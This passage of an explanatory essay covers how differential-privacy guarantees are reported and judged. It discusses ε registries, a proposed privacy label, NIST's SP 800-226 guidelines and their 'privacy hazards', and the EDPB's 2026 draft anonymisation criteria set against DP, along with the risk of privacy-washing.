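This is the shared learning that Dwork and colleagues hoped for, but it could also spread bad habits. If most of the listed companies use an ε of 10, a newcomer may conclude that 10 is normal and therefore safe. Dwork and colleagues wanted organizations to publish their reasons as well as their ε values, which would at least let a newcomer see whether anyone had a good argument for 10.

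The practitioners also worried about the work of preparing an entry, the risk of making their choices public, and who would check the quality of the entries. Checking matters because a registry contains only what companies believe or want others to believe. A company that shuffled its data but calculated ε for Poisson sampling would enter the wrong value in good faith.

### A label for experts

A registry helps people who know it exists. Dibia and colleagues are working on a label, like the nutrition labels on food, that would present a particular system's guarantee in a standard form. Between May and August 2024, they interviewed 12 experts from 10 organizations, five of whom had played key roles in US government deployments. They asked which facts the label should include, whether it should have several layers of detail, and where to put it.

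The experts largely agreed that ε, δ and the privacy unit are vital. They also raised topics missing from Dwork and colleagues' interviews, such as the choice between central and local DP and the results of empirical privacy tests. But they didn't agree on the normal range for every parameter. That is a serious gap, because readers of a label with "ε = 8" must work out for themselves whether 8 is a lot, without anything like the recommended daily amount of salt on a food label. Reporting μ from Gaussian differential privacy, as Gomez and colleagues propose, would make labels easier to compare, but readers would still need to know how large a μ is acceptable.

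Dibia and colleagues designed the label for technical readers, and expect that explaining guarantees to the general public will take much more research. They also cite studies that found the privacy labels on Apple's app store hard to locate and sometimes misleading. Based on the survey about the manager, a label for ordinary users could start with the odds of a bad outcome in one sentence, and give ε, δ and the privacy unit below for anyone who wants to check them.

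### NIST's guidelines

NIST, a US government agency, has published the most detailed official advice on judging these claims. It released a draft of its guidelines in December 2023 and the final version, Special Publication 800-226, on March 6, 2025. Its announcement, *New NIST Publication*, lists policymakers, business owners and software engineers among the intended readers.

The pyramid in the guidelines has ε at the top and data collection at the base. Each part depends on the parts below it, so anyone evaluating a claim has to examine them all. In the draft, Near and Darais put the privacy unit beside ε because the two together measure the guarantee's strength most directly. Further down, they list side channels, which are indirect leaks such as the time a program takes to run.

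Near and Darais also mark "privacy hazards", common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice, such as relying on a large ε. They describe values up to 1 as a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases, and note that many deployments use values between 1 and 20, where the protection is less certain.

Another hazard is comparing guarantees with different values of δ or different privacy units. The draft also discusses what happens when an organization mixes differentially private releases with other releases about the same people.

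Some of the advice concerns accuracy. Noise can make a small count negative, and an agency may replace it with zero because a town can't have −3 residents of a certain age. But the agency doesn't lower the counts that are too high, so small groups come out too large on average. Near and Darais warn that such effects can create or magnify bias, which matters to anyone who uses the statistics to distribute money or political power.

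The guidelines are voluntary. Near and Darais called the draft a first step toward a standard, which would prescribe settings or solutions for every hazard. Testers could then certify systems that met the standard. They thought certification was especially important because guarantees are hard to explain to non-experts, who could rely on a certificate without understanding the details. The surveys of users support that argument, since even the best explanation covered only one simple question.

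The limit is hard to set. If the standard required ε ≤ 1 for each person, many existing deployments would fail, including the 2020 census and most of Google's keyboard models. If it allowed 20, a certificate would become a tool for privacy-washing. Gary Howarth of NIST, who co-wrote the guidelines, says in NIST's announcement of the final version that there is "no simple answer" for how to balance privacy with usefulness, and that organizations must decide each time they use DP. He may be right, but case-by-case decisions are hard to reconcile with a certificate that means the same thing for every product.

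NIST revised the draft after the public consultation in which Cummings and colleagues raised the danger of privacy-washing. According to Howarth, the changes made the language more precise and less ambiguous. The final version also includes flow charts, interactive tools and sample code. These help an organization that wants to get its guarantee right, but nothing in the guidelines forces a company to reveal one that is weak. (NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, which has since banned noise in the Census Bureau's statistics.)

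### What European law asks instead

The GDPR's test for anonymous data is whether someone could identify a person from it, whatever method the organization used. On July 7, 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which explains how to apply this test. The final version will replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The public consultation closed on October 30.

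The EDPB says the same data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another. In one example, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The hospital may be able to identify the patients while the institute can't, so whether the data is personal for the institute has to be assessed separately. But a company can't avoid the law by hiring a contractor who doesn't know the customers' names, because if the contractor works on the company's behalf, the data counts as personal for both.

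Differential privacy is similar, because the same noise can give one ε against a server's operator and another against the public. A clinic that publishes a model trained with central DP might have a good case that the model is anonymous for the people who download it. But the patients' original messages would still be personal data for the clinic, with all the legal duties that follow.

The draft sets out three criteria:

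- No Record Isolation: the data contains no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record with one about the same person in another dataset, either with certainty or with high likelihood.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person.

Data counts as anonymous if it meets all three. If it fails one, the organization has to examine whether the failure would let someone identify a person. The chance of identification doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice.

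The third criterion closely resembles the definition of differential privacy. The EDPB doesn't want to forbid general knowledge, so it has to separate what people learn about John Smith from his own data and what they learn from everyone else's. It can do this by running the anonymization process twice, once on the original dataset D and once on a copy D′ without his data. If someone can draw the same conclusion about him from both results, the conclusion comes from the population and doesn't violate the criterion. The case of Mr. S, the smoker whose insurer learned about his risk from a study of other people, would pass this test.

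DP compares the same two datasets, but it also limits how much the results may differ, and does so for every possible dataset. An ε of 0.1 per patient with a negligible δ is strong evidence that a clinic's model meets the third criterion. At ε = 8, the clinic would need other evidence, such as failed attacks.

The privacy unit also has to match the EDPB's comparison, which removes everything that relates to John. The EDPB notes that one piece of information may relate to several people, so when Bob texts Charlie about Alice's divorce, the message would count as Alice's data too. A per-user guarantee doesn't cover everything that relates to a person, and a per-sequence guarantee like VaultGemma's falls even further short.

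The draft is in some ways stricter than the methods in the previous section. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, so a low average risk is not enough. The EDPB also cautions against assuming that nobody will be motivated to attack, and it does not treat a contract as equal to a legal prohibition. Contracts may only supplement technical protection, and this limit is relevant to the Google search data.

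The legal test takes cost, time and the available technology into account, so it gives less weight than DP does to attacks that are possible only in theory. A model with a large ε could therefore be legally anonymous if realistic attacks fail. But the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, and data that becomes identifiable counts as personal again.

The EDPB also addresses privacy-washing directly, telling organizations to avoid ambiguous or misleading statements about anonymization and not to use words such as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. A company might try to get around this by calling its data "differentially private" instead, which could be true at any finite ε. Regulators would have to decide whether that counts as ambiguous.

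The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* points out that the draft doesn't tell organizations when to use differential privacy, k-anonymity or synthetic data, and calls it "a good legal map but a poor engineering standard". A small company or a hospital may struggle to work out what every possible attacker could do. The commentary proposes that data should be presumed anonymous if the organization uses recognized methods, documents its tests and undergoes independent audits. Others could challenge that presumption with evidence.

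Such a presumption would give companies a strong reason to adopt DP, and the tests and audits would catch some errors that would be missed if companies only had to claim they used it. But regulators would have to decide which forms of DP qualify. If they accepted DP without setting conditions for ε, δ and the privacy unit, a company could qualify with an ε of 15 per message, and anyone who doubted that its data was anonymous would have to prove that it wasn't.
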